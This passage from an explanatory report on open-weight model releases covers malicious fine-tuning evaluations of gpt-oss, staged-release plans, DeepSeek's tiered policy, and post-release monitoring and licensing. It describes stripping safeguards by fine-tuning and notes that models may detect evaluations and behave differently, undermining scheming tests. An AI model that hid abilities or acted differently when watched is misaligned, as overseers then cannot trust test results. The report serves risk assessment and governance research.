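| TroubleshootingBench | Explain failures in protocols that are not online | Set by 12 specialists with PhDs | Below o3, clearly above the open-weight models |

*Biology results reported by Wallace and colleagues.*

The fine-tuned model was very good at written questions but still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

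#### Cybersecurity

The cyber training used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a message to find hidden text. The model could use a terminal and browse the web. To prevent cheating, Wallace and colleagues blocked every site they could find that contained solutions.

The training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. On five simulated networks, all the models, including o3, failed every time unless the testers gave them hints.

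According to Wallace and colleagues, removing refusals could not improve gpt-oss's performance on cyber tasks because it had never refused one. Browsing didn't help much because the model did not try to browse 74 per cent of the time and found something useful only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions, or letting it choose the best of several possible next steps, improved scores by no more than four percentage points.

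An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate the percentage of professional puzzles that gpt-oss would solve at least once in *k* attempts, Wallace and colleagues used this formula:

solved = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. If the attempts were independent, α would be 1, and the chance that all k attempts fail would be (1 − p)^k. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and a lower α accounts for this. With an α of 0.5, for example, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. By fitting the formula to their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the puzzles. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but so many attempts on a live network would risk alerting the defenders.

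### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI's argument for release had two parts. The first was that the fine-tuned gpt-oss fell below the company's threshold for "High" capability in biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was on average weaker than o3.

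The other part concerned marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

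The comparison with other open-weight models is the more convincing part, because its main flaw probably led Wallace and colleagues to overestimate what gpt-oss added. They gave only gpt-oss the malicious fine-tuning, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the other models.

The absolute judgement has the opposite problem, since any failure to get the most out of gpt-oss makes the model look safer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that none of their cyber tasks involved a previously unknown flaw in real software, and that better tools might have raised the scores. They also didn't try to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. There was little room for error, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its closed models, as High in biology.

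OpenAI set the threshold, designed the main tests and made the decision. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for common standards with clear thresholds for open release, which would at least stop each developer from setting its own. Wallace and colleagues caution developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases can add up over successive releases.

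### The Inkling assessment

The AI company Thinking Machines faced an easier decision in 2026, because its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small were not at the frontier. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models might make an existing capability easier to use, since they accept images and sound and are easy to customise.

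The company's internal tests covered weapons and hacking, more ordinary harmful requests, and misuse through images and audio. The weapons and hacking tests checked both what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. For the image and audio tests, the company paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages. Both models scored about the same as other open-weight models on all of these tests.

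Four outside organisations tested the models before release. Scale AI looked for ways to make them break the company's rules. Handshake AI tested how they responded to vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues work, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models detected that they were being tested. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk compared with existing open-weight models. Those that examined safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

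Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and cyber tests. These versions still did no better than comparable open-weight models, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines used more outside testers and assessed more kinds of harm than OpenAI did, but its worst-case test was weaker. The company says it trained the models to comply, but does not describe the further training in biology and hacking that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. Its test is therefore closer to measuring a safety gap than to measuring what a well-funded attacker could achieve. The company also gives its conclusions without scores, so readers cannot judge how close the comparisons were.

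The result also depends heavily on the year. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models such as DeepSeek R1. By July 2026, CAISI (2026) had rated the open-weight GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model from the previous December. A developer could therefore find no material added risk from a much more capable model in 2026 than in 2025. Thinking Machines accepts that its reasoning will have to change as its own models approach the frontier, and plans to publish more detailed criteria, including conditions for stopping a release.

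### Which attacker, and how much testing?

OpenAI's threshold in biology concerns novices, yet its simulated attacker could spend a million dollars on computing. This makes sense because attackers can share their work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes four types:

- Ordinary users run models as they find them, with published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
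- Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public software.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build complex agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, computing power and private data comparable to a developer's.

The developer of a closed model can try to choose which of these people get access, but a public release gives access to all of them at once. The framework therefore recommends a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones.

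Zhang proposes describing attackers more exactly, by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. Developers would choose this profile before testing, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. This would stop a developer from dismissing the attacker as unrealistic after seeing a bad result. Detailed profiles would also make results easier to compare, since a model that is safe against a lone amateur may not be safe against a criminal group.

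By this standard, Wallace and colleagues described their attacker well, specifying skill, data and money, but they left out time. A team that keeps improving a model for a year may get further than one that does a single training run. Profiles make a test's assumptions visible, but the person who eventually causes harm may not match any profile.

Few developers could afford to simulate an attacker with a million-dollar budget for every release, and it would be of little use for a small, weak model. The framework therefore scales testing to how capable the model is compared with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that matches them would go through a standard set of tests, and one well below them would need only simple checks.

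This saves effort, but like the lowest tier of DeepSeek's release policy, the scale becomes more lenient as other developers' models improve. The framework partly guards against this with fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. It also recommends that developers estimate the safety gap before training, when they can still choose a smaller model or invest more in safeguards.

### What remains uncertain

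A model with a perfect score on a biology test may still be unable to help someone make a weapon. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins for the steps that would hold an attacker back. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure "harmful capability uplift", meaning how much more harm a person could do with the model than with conventional tools. This requires experiments in which some people use the model and others don't. Such experiments would capture mistakes and misunderstandings that a benchmark misses. But they would still need harmless substitutes for the most dangerous tasks, and the volunteers would have to use a model without safeguards to represent the worst case.

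A low score may also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings for each attack in TamperBench because an attack that fails with one setting can succeed with another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. A developer can report how hard it tried and what it found, but it can't reliably estimate how much it missed.

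A model may also notice that it is being evaluated, as Concordia found with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and may then behave differently. This is a serious problem for tests of scheming or sabotage like Apollo's, which are meant to show what the model would do when it thinks nobody is checking. It is probably a smaller problem for tests of skill that include fine-tuning, because the training rewards success and so works against any tendency to underperform.

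Finally, the developer's testing ends on release day, but other people keep improving the model. One reader of the essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* objected that the most capable version usually doesn't exist yet at release, because others later build specialised versions and better scaffolds. The framework recommends new tests whenever a developer materially changes its training methods, a model's tools or the form of release. Those tests help with the developer's next model, but if somebody else builds a better scaffold for a model already in circulation, the developer can only test the combination and warn defenders.

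### How many developers run these tests?

Very few developers test what their weights would allow. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND publication, that evaluation methods designed for closed models overlook risks specific to open ones. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation". Of 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four criteria, and most met none. The review ended too early to include GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

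Dombrowski and colleagues had found much the same in mid-2025. Meta said it had assessed the Llama models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not publish its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 included a short test using requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried removing the safeguards before testing.

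Once the weights are public, outsiders can run the tests the developer did not run, as Dombrowski and colleagues did with Llama and Qwen. Defenders can use the results to prepare, but by then it is too late for the developer to reconsider the release.

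## How does staged release work?

OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so in February it published only a small version with 124 million weights. It added versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and published the full model in November.

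Between these steps OpenAI watched for misuse and worked with four outside research groups. One of them, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of texts that GPT-2 had written. The version with 355 million weights scored 6.07 out of 10, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so releasing the full model added little to what was already public. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's texts. By November, the company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

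But OpenAI controlled only its own copy. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, published a replica of the full model, made using about $50,000 worth of computing. For more than two months, OpenAI held back a model whose equivalent anyone could download. It's also impossible to tell whether misuse was rare because of the slow release or because GPT-2 was too weak to be much use to criminals.

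### When a stage is worth having

Each stage gives more people access to the model while the developer can still stop the release. Outsiders may find dangers that the developer's own tests missed, and defenders can use the time to patch systems or build tools. But some of the new users may be attackers. In its plan for staged release, published in July 2026, Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that every expansion of access also increases the number of people who can misuse them.

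An invented example shows when the trade is a good one. Suppose that publishing a model brings 10 units of benefit, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a hidden ability which would cause 200 units of harm. Publishing it at once has an expected value of 10 − 0.05 × 200, or zero. Now suppose the developer adds a stage that costs 1.5 units, through delay and through misuse along the way. If the hidden ability exists, the stage reveals it with probability *d*, and the developer then keeps the weights. The expected value becomes:

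10 × (1 − 0.05d) − 200 × 0.05 × (1 − d) − 1.5 = 9.5d − 1.5

With a *d* of 0.6, the stage raises the value of the whole plan from zero to 4.2. If *d* is below about 0.16, the developer would do better to publish at once. If the developer intends to publish whatever the stage reveals, *d* is effectively zero and the stage lowers the plan's value by 1.5 units. This calculation leaves out what defenders do with the extra time, which may justify a stage by itself, but only if the stage is long enough for them to act.

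### The stages that Thinking Machines proposed

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by model size. Thinking Machines would instead offer the same model to successive groups of people, who could change it more freely at some stages than at others.

A staged release would start with defenders, who would get to use the model through an API before the public does. They could find and patch weaknesses in their own systems and work out what attackers will try later. Similarly, security researchers who find a flaw in a program customarily tell its maker privately, so that the maker can ship a fix before the flaw becomes public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in much the same way.

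Vetted defenders would then get hosted fine-tuning, because a model they have adapted is often more useful to them than a general one. Thinking Machines points to the winners of the American defence research agency DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI likewise fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks text against a written policy. Thinking Machines accepts that fine-tuning lets a customer do more harm than an ordinary API would, although the provider keeps its usual controls. The company has a commercial interest in this stage because it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker.

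Vetted safety researchers would also get access to the model's internals. Thinking Machines compares their work to crash-testing cars. Researchers learned how shallow refusals are by studying open weights directly. They found, for instance, that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. They can also fine-tune a model to find out how dangerous it could become, which outsiders can't fully do through an API.

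Next, the developer opens the model to monitored public use. Millions of people will try things that a few hundred testers never thought of, and the developer can see which kinds of misuse appear while its filters and account bans still work. Attackers also get access at this stage, but the developer can observe what they do.

When the weights become public, all of these controls end at once. Only what people have learned and the defences they have built carry over from the earlier stages. Thinking Machines would therefore choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports at each step, so a model won't automatically reach open weights. A model that it holds back today might become safe to publish once defences improve. It adds that the stages have to move quickly, or defenders will be learning from an outdated model.

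Thinking Machines has yet to decide the hardest part of the proposal, which is what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, what should pause the process, and how to measure whether the outside world is ready. Until it does, two people could follow the same plan with the same model and make opposite decisions.

### Giving researchers access without giving the model away

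The stage for safety researchers is the most fragile, because one leak can turn it into a public release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama models only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. A developer can reduce this risk by having researchers work on its own machines, where they can inspect and alter the model but can't copy it. However, the researchers then depend on the developer's goodwill and can't be sure their work will stay private.

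A developer can also split the model. Suppose it has 80 layers and the developer publishes the first 60. The user's computer runs the text through those 60 layers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers, and sends the lists to the developer. The developer's servers run the remaining 20 layers and return the next token. The user can study and modify most of the model, while the developer can still refuse to serve someone.

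This arrangement makes the model slower and prevents it from running offline, because every new token requires a trip across the network. The developer receives numbers rather than the user's text, but may be able to reconstruct much of the text from them. A determined user could also try to train replacements for the missing layers. This may take far less computing than building a model from scratch, because the user has the published layers and can record the missing layers' inputs and outputs. Publishing fewer layers would make the replacements harder to train but leave the user with less to study. Casper's doubts about split designs therefore seem justified.

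### GLM-5.3 and the framework behind it

Zhipu staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk that people would misuse its abilities. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu and Concordia AI published in November, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Broader access and an API followed. Zhipu published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

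The order matches the Thinking Machines plan fairly well, except for the fine-tuning stage. But the framework's short account of the release doesn't include test results or mention any finding that would have led Zhipu to withhold the weights. Either Zhipu and its partners missed the attack skills and weak safeguards that Anthropic's researchers reported in September, or they knew of them and considered them acceptable. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't tell whether the first stage worked.

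The framework itself is more explicit about how a developer should decide. It asks the developer to weigh four factors:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, from a criminal to a mistake in connecting it to other software.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without safeguards.
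- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when where it runs, who can use it and what it can do together create more risk than society can absorb. Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in old hospital software. If the developer offers it as a service, it runs in one known environment, the developer can turn away suspicious customers, and the relevant capability is what the model can do with its safeguards in place. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone may run the model anywhere, with its safeguards removed. The same model may therefore be acceptable as a service but not as a download, which is why Concordia and Zhipu want a lower capability threshold for open weights.

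Because of the fourth factor, the answer can change even if the model doesn't. Publishing the model may be acceptable once the hospitals have replaced their old software. Concordia and Zhipu also think defenders can raise resilience by building tools with open weights, provided they do so faster than attackers benefit. The framework has no scale for any of the factors and relies on an overall judgement. It leaves loss of control off its list of risks that open release makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence, and so differs from Amodei on that subject.

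The judgement puts each model in one of three zones. A model is in the green zone if its risk is broadly acceptable even after other people remove its refusals or fine-tune it for harm. The developer can release the weights of such a model straight away, with documentation and a channel for feedback. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take precautions, so the developer should restrict or stage access, for example by offering an API while it considers whether to publish the weights. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, and the developer suspends its release until it has re-evaluated it. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, only hosting sites, defenders and other outsiders can still do anything about it.

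Yellow-zone risks are the difficult case because the companion framework for frontier models in general manages them with identity checks, filters and other controls that a developer loses when it publishes the weights. A yellow model should therefore have become green before the last stage, either because the tests went better than expected or because defences improved. If it is still yellow, time spent in earlier stages does not justify publishing the weights.

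### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page document, *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which sets out three tiers called L1, L2 and L3. The journalist Cheng Qian describes it in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules: not every model can be open-sourced".

DeepSeek offers its models both as an online service and as downloadable weights, and ChinaTechNews reports that each now needs its own approval. Permission to put a model online no longer implies permission to publish it. In either case the evaluators have to answer three questions about each risk area, which Zhao Pengchao lists in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026):

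1. What can the model do?
2. Is it inclined to do it?
3. Can the precautions available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level?

The answer to the third question can depend on how a model is released, because a hosted service has filters that a download lacks. DeepSeek will therefore test every candidate for open release with its service-level safeguards switched off, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports. This is better than testing only the finished product, but it seems weaker than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, because switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place and none of the published accounts of the policy mentions hostile fine-tuning. The second question is also less useful for open weights. If a model can deceive people but isn't inclined to, that is reassuring while it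 runs on DeepSeek's own servers, but anyone who has the weights can train it to be inclined to deceive.

#### An invented model

To illustrate the tiers, suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is weak in biology but as good at hacking as any other model. The scores below are invented because DeepSeek sets no numerical limits.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
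|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 82 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 65 | 78 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 55 | L1 |
| Average | 54.5 | 60 | 72 | Not used |

DeepSeek's policy classifies each area separately, so the new model's weakness in biology doesn't offset its strength in hacking. A single file contains all of the model's abilities, so the strictest classification has to govern the whole release. A policy based on overall rankings would let the model through, because on average it is weaker than the best model people can already download.

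DeepSeek could probably still offer the model online. It would have to show that its filters and monitoring kept the hacking risk acceptable, and it could tighten them later if it was wrong.

When releasing the weights, DeepSeek needs to follow only the standard procedures for biology and loss of control. Manipulation is in L2, so DeepSeek has to analyse how close the model comes to its red lines and take precautions, preferably ones that still work after release. It also has to consider publishing in phases and get its ethics committee's approval. Cyberattack is in L3, so DeepSeek may publish only if the analysis shows a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

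Suppose that the red line is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help, and that the model has failed at this in all ten simulated attempts. Those failures don't show that the model is well below the line, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts has about a 6 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. By the usual statistical standard, ten failures rule out only success rates above 26 per cent. A hundred failures would rule out rates above 3 per cent, but even a model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time would probably get in at least once in 25 attempts. If an attack cost 42 dollars, as AISI measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a criminal could afford that many. So the committee should want far more than ten runs, and some evidence that fine-tuning and better tools wouldn't change the result.

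If DeepSeek can't show a margin, it can keep offering the model as a service, publish a weaker one, or try to remove some of the model's hacking ability and test again. Cheng reports that DeepSeek will not release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

### Who judges the evidence?

At DeepSeek, a committee made up mostly of the company's own staff decides on releases. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, Liu Xiaojie reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. They come from management, security, legal affairs, policy, model development, product and operations, and the committee invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases. This helps keep the tests independent,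 but the committee still includes people whose job is to release products.

DeepSeek has to state in each new model's documentation which risks it evaluated, summarise the results and explain why it decided to publish the model. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models, which is where an outside check would be most useful.

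The committee also doesn't examine models that are in L1 in all four areas, which can be released under the standard procedures. Whether a model gets examined therefore depends a good deal on who assigns the tier, which tests they use and which rival models they compare it with. In the invented example, manipulation is in L2 by a single point, but real scores are less precise than that, as GLM-5.2's two different results on ExploitBench showed. A company that wanted to avoid its committee could often find a respectable test on which its model scored slightly below its rivals. A sensible rule would put every close case in the higher tier.

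The outside tests of Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outsiders a say about the facts but not about the decision.

### Does commercial pressure turn the stages into a formality?

Liu ends by doubting that a company will keep its own safety promises once they conflict with its business. Open-weight developers have good reason to publish quickly. Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI compete with American closed models by offering lower prices and models that customers can run and adapt themselves. A developer that holds back its best weights gives up part of what attracts its customers. Political signals are also mixed. Webster describes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for openness and also for security and control.

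The clearest warning sign in a staged release is a publication date that the developer sets in advance, as Moonshot AI did for both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. A wait of two weeks or less may help hosting companies prepare their machines, but it has little value as a safety stage because the developer has already told its customers that it will publish the model. GPT-2's stages took nearly nine months, although the model was far less dangerous.

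Companies sometimes accept delays. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so it could improve its safeguards. But Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during the delay, and it hadn't promised anyone the weights.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, is now a test case for staged release. It launched M4 on 3 December 2026. According to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026), M4 has 2.74 trillion weights, nearly as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and MiniMax calls it the most intelligent model it has trained. People can already use it through an API. TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a software directory listing, reports that MiniMax has promised to publish the weights, but only after its own staff and outsiders evaluate the model's safety, which it hopes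 to finish within weeks. There was no licence or release date when the listing appeared.

So MiniMax has held back some abilities as well as, for now, the weights. TrustList reports that the public version of M4 has reduced cybersecurity skills and that a separate Cyber edition will go only to approved security research institutions. This is staging by ability, a third approach alongside OpenAI's staging by size and the Thinking Machines plan of staging by audience. It could give defenders a better tool than the one attackers can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reason for caution, since it was still highly capable of cyberattacks after a similar reduction. And if MiniMax reduced the skills by training M4 to avoid such tasks, a modest amount of fine-tuning may bring them back.

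Making publication depend on the results is better than announcing a date, because MiniMax can still decide not to publish. But "within weeks" gives outside evaluators very little time to study a model of this size, and defenders very little time to act on the findings. If the results are bad, withholding the weights will disappoint customers who expect them, and whether MiniMax does so will be better evidence about staged release than any policy document.

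### What happens when a rival publishes first?

If a rival publishes an equally capable model while a developer is halfway through a staged release, the developer loses most of what it hoped to gain by waiting, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. The developer may still learn something about its own model, but it loses customers because of the delay. This problem arose in 2019, when Gokaslan and Cohen replicated GPT-2, and developers have no better answer to it today.

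Once one developer has published a model, it can be reasonable for another to publish a similar one, because the marginal risk is lower. But if each expects the other to publish first, both may hurry. They might prefer that both wait until defenders are ready, but neither wants to be the only one to wait. A promise by one company can't solve this, but a common standard might if enough developers kept to it.

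DeepSeek's tiers can move a long way when rivals publish stronger models. Suppose that a month after the tests in the table, another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 83 on cyberattack, and the best closed model reaches 90. The invented DeepSeek model, still at 82, drops from L3 straight to L1 in that area, and its weights no longer need a safety margin there. In effect, the least cautious developer has set the limit for DeepSeek too.

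The policy has two possible protections against this drift. Cheng reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a release's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk, which should make a long series of small increases visible. The other protection is the fixed red lines, but the policy requires an analysis against them only in L2 and L3. If a rival's open-weight model has already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model may have crossed it too and still be in L1. DeepSeek could close this gap by comparing every model with the red lines and using the comparison with rivals only to decide how much further testing a model needs.

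## What can be monitored after the weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see what people do with them, but other organisations can still see some of it. In 2025 CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, and its staff reviewed 87 papers on the subject. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant who called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The paper collects practitioners' difficulties but does not measure how well any kind of monitoring works, so the firmest numbers come from studies of the sites where people share models.

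### Who still sees something

The non-profit Partnership on AI has mapped the organisations between the developer of an open model and its users, including adapters, who modify models, and hosting services. A hosting service such as Hugging Face can see the files people upload, the descriptions and licence labels they attach, and the number of downloads, but not what happens to a file after it is downloaded. A company that runs the model for customers can see their requests and the model's answers. A cloud provider that rents out machines knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long, but does not normally look at what they are computing.

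Investigators are the last to get involved and have to work with the evidence an incident left, such as a text, an image, network traces or a seized computer.

Developers can also look for indirect signs of misuse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests watching for abuse of comparable closed services, because people probably try similar things with downloaded models. This will miss the more careful criminals, who have good reason to avoid a service that keeps records.

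### Altered models and the sites that host them

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, which is consistent with the roughly 7,000 that Casper found by searching Hugging Face. Neither figure is an exact count, because several files may be compressed copies of one altered model and nobody can count the versions that people keep private. Researchers have also found variants fine-tuned for malicious tasks, which goes further than removing refusals.

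According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many of these generators run on an ordinary laptop, where no company can see what is being made, so the sites that distribute them are one of the few places where anyone can intervene before the images are made. Developers could intervene earlier by filtering their training data. But when Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of image and video models commonly used for deepfakes, they found mention of choosing training data with safety in mind only in the reports for FLUX and Wan.

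A hosting site can find forbidden models by following up users' complaints, searching names and descriptions, or testing the files. Once it has identified one, it can find exact copies by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Searching by name works only while uploaders label their models honestly. They do so now because they want people to find an "uncensored" model, and a ban would give them a reason to call it something else.

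Testing the models would be more reliable, but Casper and colleagues note that sites like Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. There are too many models, their designs vary, and new ones arrive constantly. Running even one query on an altered copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take a machine with about eight of the best chips.

Sites also have to decide what deserves removal. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down models relating to Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. In one case, staff argued that people were clearly using a "Xi singing" model for political purposes, which broke a custom licence on one of its components. Hugging Face at first redacted the record of the request and restored part of it only after press reports. The case shows that a hosting site can remove a model without going to court, and why people might not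 want it to have that power.

### Do licence restrictions survive?

Some developers publish their weights under licences that forbid harmful uses. One such licence, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), requires anyone who passes on the model or a version of it to impose the same restrictions on their users. These licences are difficult to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that copyright may not cover a model's weights, and that a developer may be unable to sue someone who got the model from a third party. Use restrictions are also far from universal. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8 per cent of the models it covered had custom licences with use restrictions, and that Google's Gemma models, which made up another 3.4 per cent, had a separate use policy.

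Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested whether licence restrictions on harmful uses remain visible as people modify a model and upload the result. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between a model and another derived from it. They used a program to classify each licence by whether it contained such restrictions. The program was right on about 95 per cent of 200 licences that a person and a language model had labelled. Xu and colleagues then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with restrictions through up to ten steps of modification.

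The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell roughly by half every 1.31 steps:

share after *h* steps = 2^(−h/1.31)

On this curve, about 59 per cent of models still show a restriction after one step, 20 per cent after three and 2 per cent after seven. Xu and colleagues also measured the share of descendants whose public records were clear enough to judge whether they were restricted. That share was 38 per cent after one step, rose above half at times between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26 per cent at the sixth and 9 per cent at the seventh. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because by then more than 80 per cent of models have missing or ambiguous records.

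The first round of modification seems more important than the seventh, because most records are already unusable after the first and few people use models from deep in a family tree. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 7 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to models that had been through two or more rounds. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), which traced 880,057 models, also found that records are lost early. In some groups, including the Gemma family, half of the direct descendants had no licence information. Other uploaders had replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) calls this "license laundering" and reports that 65 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag.

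Licence restrictions persist better in ordinary software than in models. Xu and colleagues scored the licences of packages in PyPI, the main Python package library, from 0 for fully permissive to 1 for strict. Starting from strict packages, the average score fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. They suggest that software does better because a package has to name the packages it depends on, whereas a fine-tuned model can run without naming its parent. The comparison is loose because the measures used for software and models differ.

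Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if Hugging Face changed its rules. Having unlabelled models automatically inherit their parents' restrictions did not move the horizon at all when the rule was applied to fewer than half of them, because many family trees contain no usable licence to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with "restricted" as the default, worked better. When applied to 75 per cent of unlabelled models, this rule moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average, though individual runs ranged from 8 to more than 30. Because the simulation counts a default label as an answer, it shows that the records would be more complete, but it does not test whether the labels would be correct or whether anyone would obey them.

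Criminals can ignore a licence, but it still gives honest businesses a rule to follow and hosting sites a reason to remove a model.

### Identifying a model without its label

If the label is missing or false, an investigator needs other evidence of the model's provenance (where it came from). Casper and colleagues describe several methods for finding such evidence.

| Method | What the tester needs | What a match establishes | What weakens it |
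|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | Both models' files | The models share an ancestor | Merging, distillation, deliberate disguise |
| Secret response trained into the model | A way to send it requests | A service is running this model or a version of it | Fine-tuning, distillation |
| Watermark in generated text | A fairly long text and a secret key | The text probably came from this model or a version of it | Fine-tuning, merging, rewording |
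| Proof of training | A cryptographic record from the developer | The developer trained the model as stated, for instance without certain data | Computing costs too high for large models |

Comparing two models' weights can show whether one was fine-tuned from the other, without cooperation from the developer or the uploader. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately have unrelated weights, while fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. A statistical test can distinguish these cases for any one pair with little computation, but mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, and potentially thousands of new models arrive each day. A site could reduce the work by comparing uploads only with well-known base models.

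The method works less well on merged models, which combine the weights of several others, and on distilled models, which need not share any of the original's weights. Even a match shows only ancestry; a hospital's version of a model and a fraudster's may resemble the original equally closely.

#### Watermarks in text

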